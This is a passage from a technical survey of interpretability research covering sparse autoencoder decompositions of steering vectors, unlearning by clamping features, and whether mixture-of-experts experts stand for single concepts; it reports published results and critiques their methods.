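Passing a steering vector through an SAE's encoder may not reveal why the vector works, because the feature activations can be almost the same as those for a vector of zeros. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* with a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B, computed by difference-in-means from 340 pairs of prompts. The most active feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros. The second most active had 36.3 and 35.9.

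For a vector of zeros, the feature activations come entirely from the encoder's offsets (aᵢ in the earlier formula). The offsets cancel content present in every normal model activation. Suppose normal model activations have a component of −90 along a feature's encoder direction, whatever the text. Training then gives the feature an offset of about +90, which keeps it near zero most of the time. But a steering vector is the difference between two sets of model activations, so the −90 in each cancels out. If the remaining difference is 5, the feature's activation is 5 + 90 = 95, nearly all of it from the offset.

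The corrigibility vector was also much shorter than a normal activation, so the offsets dominate even more. Lengthening it would fix that but wouldn't restore the missing −90. Mayne and colleagues describe steering vectors as outside the SAE's training distribution.

The code also can't contain negative numbers. A steering vector can work partly by moving the model away from something, and 51.2% of the features active on the corrigibility prompts were more active on the negative examples than on the positive ones. These features should have negative values in the steering vector's code, but the encoder sets them to zero.

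A negative part of a steering vector can even show up as a different, positive feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative examples and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. The direction of feature 14004 is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517, with a cosine of −0.82. A vector with −5 units of one direction therefore has a component of −5 × −0.82 = 4.1 along the other. The SAE gave feature 14004 a value of zero and made feature 3517 active, although 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt. A reader of this result would conclude that the vector adds a concept that hardly occurs in the examples.

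A strange decomposition of a steering vector doesn't show that the SAE lacks the relevant features. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations from positive and negative examples separately, then subtracting the codes. This gives the SAE ordinary activations as input and allows negative coefficients, but it introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. SDCV, which cleans up steering vectors, also encodes individual activations first. *AbsTopK* (2025) changes the SAE itself so that a feature can take either sign.

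The negative parts may also help explain why difference-in-means did better than single SAE features in AxBench. Amplifying one feature only adds that feature's direction, while a difference vector also subtracts whatever is typical of the negative examples.

### When one feature isn't the whole concept

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that an SAE's features match the model's concepts. The features can add up to the right activation and still divide it in a way that makes them poor controls individually. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses reconstruction to estimate how complete an SAE is only because nobody has a list of the model's concepts to compare the features with.

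Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE divides a concept among several narrower features. A small SAE might have one baseball feature, while a larger one has separate features for players, scores and stadiums. If the stadium feature is clamped to zero, the model can still discuss players, and amplifying it produces text about stadiums rather than baseball in general. The steering vectors in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* combine between 100 and 1,500 features, so no single feature has to represent the whole concept.

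In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in particular cases because a more specific feature has taken over its contribution. Suppose words starting with S add (1, 0) to the residual stream and the word "snake" also adds (0, 1), so the activation for "snake" is (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this activation from an S-word feature and a snake feature, each with an activation of 1, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But if the snake feature writes along (1, 1), that feature alone can rebuild the activation at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an S-word feature that is active on every such word except "snake". The feature's label fits nearly every example, but clamping the feature to zero does nothing when the word is "snake", because it is already inactive there.

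Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few features and mixes related concepts. Suppose Spain is represented by (1, 0) and football by (0, 1), half the texts about Spain mention football, and no other texts do. If the SAE has only one feature for both, the direction that minimises the squared error is about (0.85, 0.53). An automatic labeller would probably call this feature "Spain", because it is active on every text about Spain. But adding 4 units of it adds 3.4 of Spain and 2.1 of football.

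Changing the size of the dictionary tends to trade one problem for another, because a larger dictionary reduces hedging but also creates the specific features that cause splitting and absorption.

An SAE's units also change with its size. Engels and colleagues cite a comparison by Bussmann and colleagues in which larger SAEs gained some features that smaller ones lacked, along with finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. What counts as one unit therefore depends partly on the size the researcher chose, which is what people mean when they call SAE features non-canonical. If SAEs found the model's own basic units, a larger SAE should only add the missing ones. A user looking for a baseball feature might find one, several or none, depending on which SAE she downloads. Good scores also don't show which features are the right ones, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse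 Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can function well without reproducible features.

Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to reduce absorption. Researchers train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, and each one has to reconstruct the activation. In a small dictionary without a snake feature, the feature for words starting with S has to be active on "snake" to keep the error down. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which presents public SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, notes that earlier work found that this kind of training reduces absorption. However, a dictionary small enough to prevent absorption may be so small that it causes hedging. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that sets of SAE features can also be unstable, and much of its evidence comes from the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

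### Removing knowledge by clamping features

Unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, is a demanding test of whether features cover a concept, because anything the chosen features miss may still produce the right answer. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models fail biology questions without losing other abilities. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options.

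The first experiment used a feature that was active on text about evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Clamping the feature to 0 wherever it was active had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. When the clamp was lowered to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. A clamp that low removes the feature and also pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction. In this case, accuracy on unrelated questions was largely unaffected by clamps as low as −30.

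Making the model fail more of the biology questions took more features and caused more damage. With 10 to 50 features, Farrell and colleagues could make Gemma 2 2B fail about as many questions as with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on unwanted topics. The SAE method lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it interfered less with predicting ordinary web text. They concluded that the approach would need a large change to SAE training or to the intervention to succeed.

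To test whether the decoder directions mattered, they also tried keeping the rule for when to intervene but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much worse than the original method in Gemma 2 2B, but about as well in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the SAE seems to have been useful mainly for recognising the topic, after which a large push in an arbitrary direction was enough to spoil the answer.

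Later methods make more use of this ability to recognise topics. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) selected ten features typical of the unwanted biology texts. When any of them was active above a threshold, they clamped a single other feature, labelled as related to refusal. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU and 25% for guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.5% with the clamp but didn't fall with RMU. On this measure the clamp had more side effects than RMU, although Khoriaty and colleagues claim it had fewer. They clamped the refusal feature to −500, which pushes the model away from refusal, so the method probably worked by disrupting the answers rather than by making the model decline.

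*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reduced the side effects by considering the whole prompt before intervening. Its method, DSG, computes the share of tokens that activate at least one selected feature. It clamps the features only if this share exceeds a threshold that 95% of ordinary texts stay below, so a single biology term in a history question shouldn't trigger clamping.

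Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on questions that Gemma 2 2B had always answered correctly, so the unaltered model scored 100%. DSG lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. With each method, the model kept about 99% of its MMLU accuracy. This reverses the 2024 result, in which RMU performed better. Muhamed and colleagues chose each method's best setting using its scores on these same tests, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

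In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (September 2026) leave the SAE features unchanged and feed them into a small classifier that monitors the model while it writes. If the classifier recognises an unwanted topic, the reply becomes "I don't know". The method greatly reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, although they tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its failures are also easier to understand than those of a clamp, because unwanted knowledge gets through when the classifier misses a case, and other answers suffer only when it raises a false alarm.

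These results make SAEs look more useful for unlearning than they did in 2024, but mostly as detectors, the role in which they also did better in AxBench. None of the methods removes knowledge from the model's weights, and Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can easily remove the intervention.

Reconstruction scores are also a poor guide to whether an SAE will work for unlearning. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a group of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B recovered 98% to 99.7% of the loss but scored only 0.006 to 0.051 on an unlearning test. These SAEs had around 1,000 to 2,000 active features per token, far more than most, so the contrast may be smaller for sparser ones.

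### Influence and necessity

Steering strongly enough with the evolution feature changed the model's answer to the question about bats, but clamping the feature to zero changed nothing. The model therefore didn't need the feature to be active. A successful intervention is evidence that a feature influences a behaviour, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature.

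Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever the activations of two features add up to more than 3, and both are normally 4. Clamping either one to zero leaves a total of 4, so the answer stays the same. Clamping one to −2 leaves a total of 2, so the answer disappears even though the other feature is still fully active. Any other part of the model that contributed slightly more than 1 would then bring the answer back. A researcher who tried only the stronger clamp might wrongly conclude that she had found where the model stores the knowledge.

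*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, June 2026) distinguishes a "causal handle", a feature that can change a behaviour, from a "complete bottleneck", without which the behaviour can't occur. In the paper's stress test, suppressed behaviour could return while the features stayed clamped.

For many uses, it is enough that a feature influences the model's behavior. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball more often doesn't care whether it could also do so by another route. But a developer who wants to guarantee that a model won't give certain answers needs to know that it has no other route to them, and a clamp that works on every test prompt doesn't establish that.

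A feature may still matter even if clamping it to zero leaves the behaviour unchanged. If an SAE has split a mechanism among several features, the behaviour may survive the removal of any one of them but not of all of them. For instance, the nine pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues removed together were clearly important as a group. Clamping a whole group to zero is therefore a better test of necessity than clamping its members one at a time. If the behaviour survives when the whole group is clamped, the researcher may have missed some features, or part of the mechanism may lie in the reconstruction error, which clamping doesn't change.

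## The argument for building sparsity into the model

Researchers use SAEs to work out which units an already trained model uses. The alternative is to train the model with small, selectively used units from the start. Two such designs, Monet and PEER, replace the feed-forward part of a layer with a very large pool of tiny experts. A researcher experimenting with both asked in a log on the forum LessWrong whether control and editing would be "more graceful" with sparse experts, because steering with SAEs had been "very flakey". *Interpretable by Construction*, another LessWrong post about such models, calls the approach a bet. Its models so far have under a billion parameters, and it doesn't claim to have shown that individual experts have single meanings.

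The argument for expecting better control has four premises:

1. Steering with SAE features fails partly because the features approximate a computation that the model doesn't carry out in those units.
2. A model trained with sparse parts computes in those parts, so researchers don't have to reconstruct anything.
3. Sparsity pushes each part towards a single concept.
4. Researchers can change a part that stands for a single concept without causing side effects.

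### What each premise would fix

The first premise is true but incomplete. Reconstruction error, the dependence of features on dictionary size, and much of the gap between how well features detect a concept and how well they control it arise because researchers train the SAE separately from the model. But steering without an SAE is unreliable too, and better units wouldn't prevent the damage from pushing activations far outside their usual range.

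The second premise, that a sparse model computes in its own parts, holds exactly for the experts. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, write the output of an MoE layer as a sum with one term for each neuron:

y = sum of (g × a × d)

Here g is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation and d is the vector that the neuron writes. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, but this sum has no error term because it is what the layer computes. The parts are also the same for everyone who studies the model, whereas an SAE's features depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Training adjusts these parts for their effect on the model's predictions, which ordinary SAE training doesn't do.

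However, the output of an ordinary dense layer is also an exact sum over its neurons. Those neurons are mostly polysemantic, so an exact sum helps only if its parts also have clear meanings. The sum also covers only the feed-forward update. In most MoE models, attention has no experts, and all the experts write to the same residual stream.

If each part of the model stood for one concept, a label could describe it fully, and turning up the part labelled "Spain" wouldn't make the model write about football. But the model could still spread one concept over several parts, so switching off one of them might change nothing.

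Safe editing would address the side effects themselves. Amplifying a part may still be unsafe even if switching it off is safe, because an expert's direction can overlap with others in the residual stream, just as an SAE feature's can.

### Sparse activations, expert selection and weights

A model can be sparse in different ways. With sparse activations, only a few neurons are active on each token. With sparse expert selection, the router picks a few experts, but each of those may use all its neurons. With sparse weights, most connections between neurons are permanently zero, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs.

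A small chess model that Yang and colleagues trained shows how far apart the first two can be. Each layer had 8 experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 in total, and the router selected 2 experts per token. With a standard activation function, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts had non-zero values. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero as in an SAE's encoder, about 313 did. The expert selection was equally sparse in both cases. (The count exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because many of the 4,091 values may have been tiny.)

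Sparse activations most directly affect whether a neuron has one meaning, because fewer concepts are present at once to interfere with one another. Sparse weights should help more with predicting where a change will spread, which is one reason researchers have built weight-sparse transformers.

### Superposition in toy mixtures of experts

Theory gives good reason to expect less superposition in an MoE than in a dense network. A dense network computes every neuron on every token, so reserving one for a rare concept is wasteful. An MoE computes a neuron only when the router selects its expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding experts to the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues.

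The networks had to compress a list of 100 artificial features and then rebuild it. The dense network had 20 dimensions for this. The MoE networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, and the router selected 1, 2 or 5 experts for each input. The researchers measured the number of stored features per dimension, where a value above 1 means superposition. This value was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose. Features can interfere only with others in the same expert, so dividing them among experts reduces the possible interference.

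But the dense network's superposition also let it store more features. It rebuilt the inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This result only partly supports the abstract's suggestion that MoEs might become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". The MoE networks were at a disadvantage, however, because they used only 4 or 5 of their 20 dimensions on any one input.

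The trend with the number of experts is also less certain than it looks. The formula for features per dimension divides by the number of selected experts, which is correct if the other terms add up how often the router uses each expert. But the paper also describes those terms as router weights, which already add up to 1. If they are router weights, the division would halve the value for the network with 10 experts and cut it to a fifth for the one with 20, regardless of what the networks had stored.

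Less superposition doesn't necessarily give each part of the model a single concept. Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" if they don't overlap. Two features stored across two neurons along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) meet that definition, but both neurons respond to both features, so switching off either neuron would damage both features.

Another experiment shows how loosely features and experts can match. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with 10 experts each and counted the features that each expert stored without much overlap. With an ordinary random start, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no such feature, 387 had one and 152 had more. An expert with one such feature handled 67% of the inputs in which that feature appeared alone, but only 18% of the mixed inputs, in which it appeared with others. Other experts would therefore still handle most of the mixed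 inputs if that expert were switched off. The match improved when the researchers set the router's starting weights to assign features to experts, but the expert's share of mixed inputs was still only 24%.

They also describe a theoretical network without superposition, which has a separate expert for every possible set of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, this takes about 75 million experts. Each feature then appears in about 3.8 million experts, and a researcher who wanted to remove the feature would have to edit all of them.

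The toy networks also leave out an important source of side effects. Their experts write directly to the output list, which has a separate entry for every feature. A real model's experts write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than the model has concepts, so their outputs can overlap even if features don't overlap inside each expert.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) studied small language models instead of toy networks. They trained a dense model and an MoE on code, scientific papers and simple stories. Each model had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. They compared the models with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that uses one list of feature activations to reconstruct both models' activity. They found 910 features mainly in the MoE, 3,226 mainly in the dense model and 18,940 in both.

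The researchers conclude that the MoE's representations are more specialised, but this fits poorly with how often the features were active. A specialised feature should usually be active less often, yet the features found mainly in the MoE were active more often than the shared ones, and those found mainly in the dense model were active less often. The researchers also didn't check what the features meant. The lower count could instead mean that the MoE has fewer distinctive features, or that the crosscoder captured them less well.

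### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues designed an MoE, called MoE-X, specifically to have readable neurons. It uses ReLU inside the experts, and its router favours experts that would have few active neurons. To avoid computing every expert, the router makes an estimate:

active neurons ≈ D × Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their values before ReLU, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a μ/σ ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 gives about 47, so the router would favor an expert with the lower ratio.

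To measure interpretability, the researchers trained models to predict the text of chess games, where the known concepts are 768 facts of the form "a white knight is on f3". For the coverage score, they found the neuron that best predicts each fact and averaged the F1 scores. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact.

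| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

*Interpretability scores on chess, where 1 is perfect (Yang and colleagues)*

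The ordinary MoE scored higher than the dense model, as the argument predicts. MoE-X mainly improved reconstruction, and nearly all of that gain came from ReLU, since the score was already 0.829 with ReLU and an ordinary router. The best result also depended on starting from a trained dense model. MoE-X trained from scratch had a slightly lower reconstruction score than the dense model trained for longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each expert seeing only some of the tokens and so getting less training.

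Coverage also favours models with more neurons, because it takes the best neuron for each fact. The researchers matched the models on parameters used per token, so MoE-X had 16,384 candidate neurons to the dense model's 4,096.

PEER and Monet, the designs from the LessWrong log, scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures, so making the parts smaller and more numerous didn't by itself make them easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues suspect that these designs scored lower because their router's scores for different experts depend on one another.

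Even for MoE-X, a coverage of 0.428 is far from one neuron per concept. A neuron would get that score if it fired on 43% of the cases and was right 43% of the times it fired. The much higher reconstruction score suggests that the model often divides a fact among several neurons, each accurate but covering only some cases. To change that fact, someone would have to find all of those neurons.

Yang and colleagues also compared MoE-X with SAEs on ordinary text, using automatically written descriptions of 1,000 neurons or features. The small MoE-X roughly matched an SAE on GPT-2 small, and the medium one did better than that SAE. But the medium model is much larger than GPT-2 small, so only the small model's comparison is close to fair.

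The advantage in accuracy is clearer. Inserting the SAE raised GPT-2's perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6 (lower is better), an increase of about 0.33 in prediction loss. The small MoE-X scored 19.4 without an SAE, though it also used more parameters per token than GPT-2 (180 million compared with 124 million).

None of these experiments tests control. The chess scores and the automatic descriptions both measure whether a neuron's activity matches a concept, and Yang and colleagues didn't change any neuron or expert to see what happened to the output. Their examples also show why it matters whether the part being changed is a neuron or a whole expert. In expert 2, one neuron is labelled as responding to times of day, another to hyphenated words and a third to repeated punctuation marks. Switching off the whole expert to change one of these would affect the others too.

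### Experts with a single neuron

One way to avoid this problem is to give each expert only one neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did this in a language model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. They call the experts "monosemantic by construction" because each reads along one direction and writes along one direction.

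But a single direction can promote unrelated words. When Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the ten words each expert promoted most, they judged about 15% of the experts clearly monosemantic and 65% moderately polysemantic. The rest either turned one kind of content into another, such as verb stems into endings, or handled very common words and formatting. The model's 8,192 output directions also can't all be perpendicular, because the residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions.

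Unlike Yang and colleagues, they tested interventions. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. But even a correct label didn't guarantee control. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

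Blocking random experts changed nothing, which Ternovtsii and Bilak present as evidence that the effects are specific. But the router selects only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would usually have been inactive. A more informative comparison would block a different expert that the router had selected.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also rewrote the output direction of the place expert, which lowered the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. This selectivity is an advantage over adding a vector at every token. But the result gives little evidence about how the edit affects texts that use the same expert for another purpose, and they didn't measure unrelated abilities such as answering exam questions.

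The router can also cause side effects. Pushing it towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by 567%, but also pushing it towards the place expert in the same layer cut that gain to 41%. When the experts were in different layers, the combined effect was nearly the sum of the two separate effects. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the conflict to the way each push changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so it could occur even if every expert had a single meaning.

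### Why a clear label doesn't guarantee a safe edit

The main objection to the fourth premise is that many behaviours can depend on a part of the model that has one clear meaning. Suppose an expert represents only bacteria. The model may use it to explain hospital hygiene, suggest how to store food and answer a question about growing a dangerous pathogen. A developer who switches the expert off to prevent the pathogen answer will also damage the answers about hygiene and food, even though the expert is monosemantic and correctly labelled.

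This differs from polysemanticity, so more sparsity wouldn't necessarily help. It makes sense for a well-trained model to reuse a concept wherever it is relevant, because a version with a separate bacteria expert for each purpose would have to learn the same facts several times. Built-in parts may therefore work better for removing a whole subject than for changing one behaviour that draws on many subjects, such as flattery or refusal.

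Wang and colleagues also found that SAE features can be readable without giving good control. Parts built into the model might do better, but their designers have to show this with interventions. Engmann, Adriano and Giese make a similar point about MoEs in *From Observation to Intervention*. Researchers often use routing statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert, to predict the effect of removing that expert, but they rarely test whether such predictions are valid.

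Meanings can also lie in combinations of parts. In the discussion of *Interpretable by Construction*, a commenter gave the example of two features that encode three animals:

| First feature | Second feature | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | dog |
| 0 | 10 | cat |
| 10 | 10 | bird |

If birds are rare in the texts a researcher examines, the first feature will look like a clean "dog" feature. But setting it to zero also turns every bird, (10, 10), into a cat, (0, 10). The model in the post can use up to 12 experts per layer on each token, which allows 66 pairs.

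The post proposes looking for such codes by checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance would predict. That test would also flag many harmless pairs, because concepts such as Spain and football occur together in ordinary text. A more direct test would be to change one expert in a pair, first while the other is active and then while it is inactive, and see whether the effect differs.

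## Whether an expert stands for one thing

If the experts in large MoE models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B stood for single concepts, anyone with access to such a model could already switch off meaningful parts of it. Four studies from 2026 examined experts in ordinary MoE models. One found that most experts have a narrow task that can be described in one sentence. The other three give reasons to doubt that a single expert is a meaningful unit.

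### Concepts in single neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside the experts. They used k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that have to recognise a concept from only k neurons. For each neuron j, they computed

aⱼ = | average activation with the concept − average activation without it |

They kept the k neurons with the largest differences, trained the classifier on those neurons alone, and measured its F1 score on tokens held back from training. If the model spreads a concept over dozens of neurons, the classifier should do badly at k = 1 and improve as k rises. If one neuron is devoted to the concept, the classifier should do nearly as well at k = 1 as at k = 64.

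The researchers compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as verbs, subscripts in mathematical formulas, comments in computer code and words containing a digit. At k = 1, the MoE models often came close to their best score, while the dense models did much worse. The gap was smaller at higher values of k. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts per layer, also beat the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which has the least sparse routing of the six, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3.

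These results fit the toy-model evidence that sparser routing reduces superposition. But a good score at k = 1 shows only that one neuron is enough to detect a concept. The neuron may also respond to other things. For example, a neuron that is active on both digits and Hungarian would still detect digits well if the test contained little Hungarian.

### Whether the probes favour MoE models

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues tried every layer of a dense model and reported the best. In the MoE models, they tried every expert in every layer. That gave OLMo-7B 32 chances to score well, OLMoE 1,024 and Qwen3 more than 6,000. Among the MoE models, the number of chances also rises almost in step with routing sparsity:

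| Model | Share of experts used per token | Experts in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 |

*Routing sparsity and number of experts, calculated from the model details in Herbst and colleagues*

The trend could therefore come partly from having more experts to choose from. This effect is larger when the test sets are small. The researchers collected 5,000 tokens per concept but gave each expert's probe only the tokens routed to that expert. An average expert in Qwen3 receives one token in 16, or about 310 of the 5,000, and a quarter of those (78) are left for testing. If a probe is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 78 tokens has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Even if all the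 experts were equally good, luck could put the best of several thousand more than ten points above the average.

Filtering the tokens can also inflate the F1 score. Half the original tokens contain the concept, but the router may send an expert mostly tokens that do. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues don't describe rebalancing the tokens after filtering, though they do note that the router already acts as a coarse filter. Since the router is part of the model, its filtering can reasonably count as part of how the model represents a concept, but some of the F1 score may then be due to the router and not to the neurons.

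For control, how much of the concept the expert covers matters more. Suppose a text contains 1,000 subscripts and the router sends 100 of them to one expert, where a single neuron detects all 100. The probe's score is perfect, but switching off that neuron does not change how the model processes the other 900.

A fairer comparison would sort a dense model's tokens into as many groups as the MoE has experts, probe within each group, and choose the best probe on separate data. Without this, the study is decent evidence that MoE models contain neurons that detect simple concepts well, but it doesn't reliably show how large their advantage over dense models is.

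### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated the whole expert as the unit of analysis. They measured how strongly an expert acts on a token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, g‖E(x)‖, and collected the 40 passages where this length was greatest for each expert. They used one language model to write a one-sentence label from 20 of these passages, and another to judge whether the label fitted ten of the remaining passages and ten passages taken from other experts.

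Most experts in the selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3 scored above 0.8. According to the labels, one expert completes chemical names ending in "-amine" or "-ium", another closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers), and another continues descriptions of Iranian provinces and counties. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in particular tokens.

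However, the 40 passages cover a tiny part of what an expert does. They came from about 62,500, and an average expert in OLMoE processes one token in eight. The label describes the expert when it is most active and may not fit the rest of its work. Sometimes the label didn't even cover all the top passages. One OLMoE expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the others included the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses.

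To check whether the labels describe the experts' effect on the output, Herbst and colleagues tested 30 experts in OLMoE on new sentences written to fit the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, one expert should be active on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. But OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that favours the word at all is automatically among the top eight.

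The router consistently selected an expert on sentences written to match it, and left it out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. This contrast supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert is active. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that the experts are selective, because the router would leave out an average expert 87.5% of the time. The results also don't show what removing an expert would do, because the researchers only calculated its contribution to the output.

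### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert usually serves many narrow and unrelated purposes. One expert, for example, is active both on instructions for C compilers and on spices and herbs. They call this superposed specialisation because their explanation resembles the one for superposition in neurons. Compiler instructions and spices hardly ever occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Topics that often occur together would interfere more, which favours putting them in different experts.

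Their other argument concerns load balancing, a common addition to MoE training that penalises uneven use of the experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can use all the experts evenly only by spreading each subject across many of them. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens can cover many subjects.

To test their view, Lasy and colleagues used SAE features as a stand-in for narrow topics. The router selects an expert when its score exceeds a threshold set by its competitors, and they estimated how much each feature raises the expert's score relative to that threshold. They took the 20 most important features for each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject should have all its features in one group. If an expert's features were a random selection, they would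 occupy about

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

groups. The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. So the features of an expert are more closely related than a random set, but far from a single topic.

Experts can average 11 groups each and still have a main theme. If ten of an expert's features concern medicine and the other ten each concern something different, they also fall into 11 groups. A broad subject may also cover several of the 50 groups, and the method assigns each feature to only one expert, which removes features that related experts share. The result is good evidence against experts having one narrow topic, but it doesn't show how many have one dominant topic and some minor ones.

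Lasy and colleagues also compared their explanations with those from Herbst and colleagues' method. A language model used each explanation to predict whether the router would select the expert, on 15 passages where it did and 85 where it didn't.

| Source of the explanation | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features (RouterInterp) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Passages where the expert writes most strongly | 0.31 | 0.38 |
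| Most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |

*Average F1 scores for predicting routing (Lasy and colleagues)*

These scores are very different from the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but much of the gap comes from the share of positive passages in each test. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive and 0.26 when 15% are. The studies also measure different things. A label based on an expert's strongest contributions may describe those well but fail to predict the many tokens where the router selects the expert and the expert adds little. These weaker contributions matter to someone who wants to switch the expert off, because doing so removes them too.

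The disagreement may also depend on what counts as one thing. An expert that closes brackets in both LaTeX and Python performs the same operation in two subjects. It might count as mixed if features are grouped by the meaning of their descriptions, but Herbst and colleagues would call it a specialist. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the processing they need. However, compiler instructions and spices have no obvious operation in common.

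The best explanations here are far from complete, scoring about 0.5 for gpt-oss-20b even with 45 SAE features per expert. They also depend on the quality of the SAE, which weakens the case for MoE as a replacement for SAEs. If people need SAE features to understand what an expert does, they still face the problems of training and interpreting an SAE.

### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

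*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) traces specialisation to the hidden state, the vector that enters the router. The router multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get one score per expert. Suppose the hidden state has three numbers. The first is expert A's score, the second is expert B's, and no expert's score uses the third. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2.1, 1, 0) then get nearly the same scores. But (2, 1, 9) gets exactly the same scores as (2, 1, 0), although the two states are far apart.

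Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound. In words,

difference in scores ≤ (router's sensitivity to the main directions) × (distance between the states along them) + remainder

The main directions are those along which hidden states vary most in real text. The remainder is the difference in router scores due to all other directions, and it is small if hidden states in real text vary little along them. Two tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores, so experts can specialise only to the extent that the hidden states already separate the inputs.

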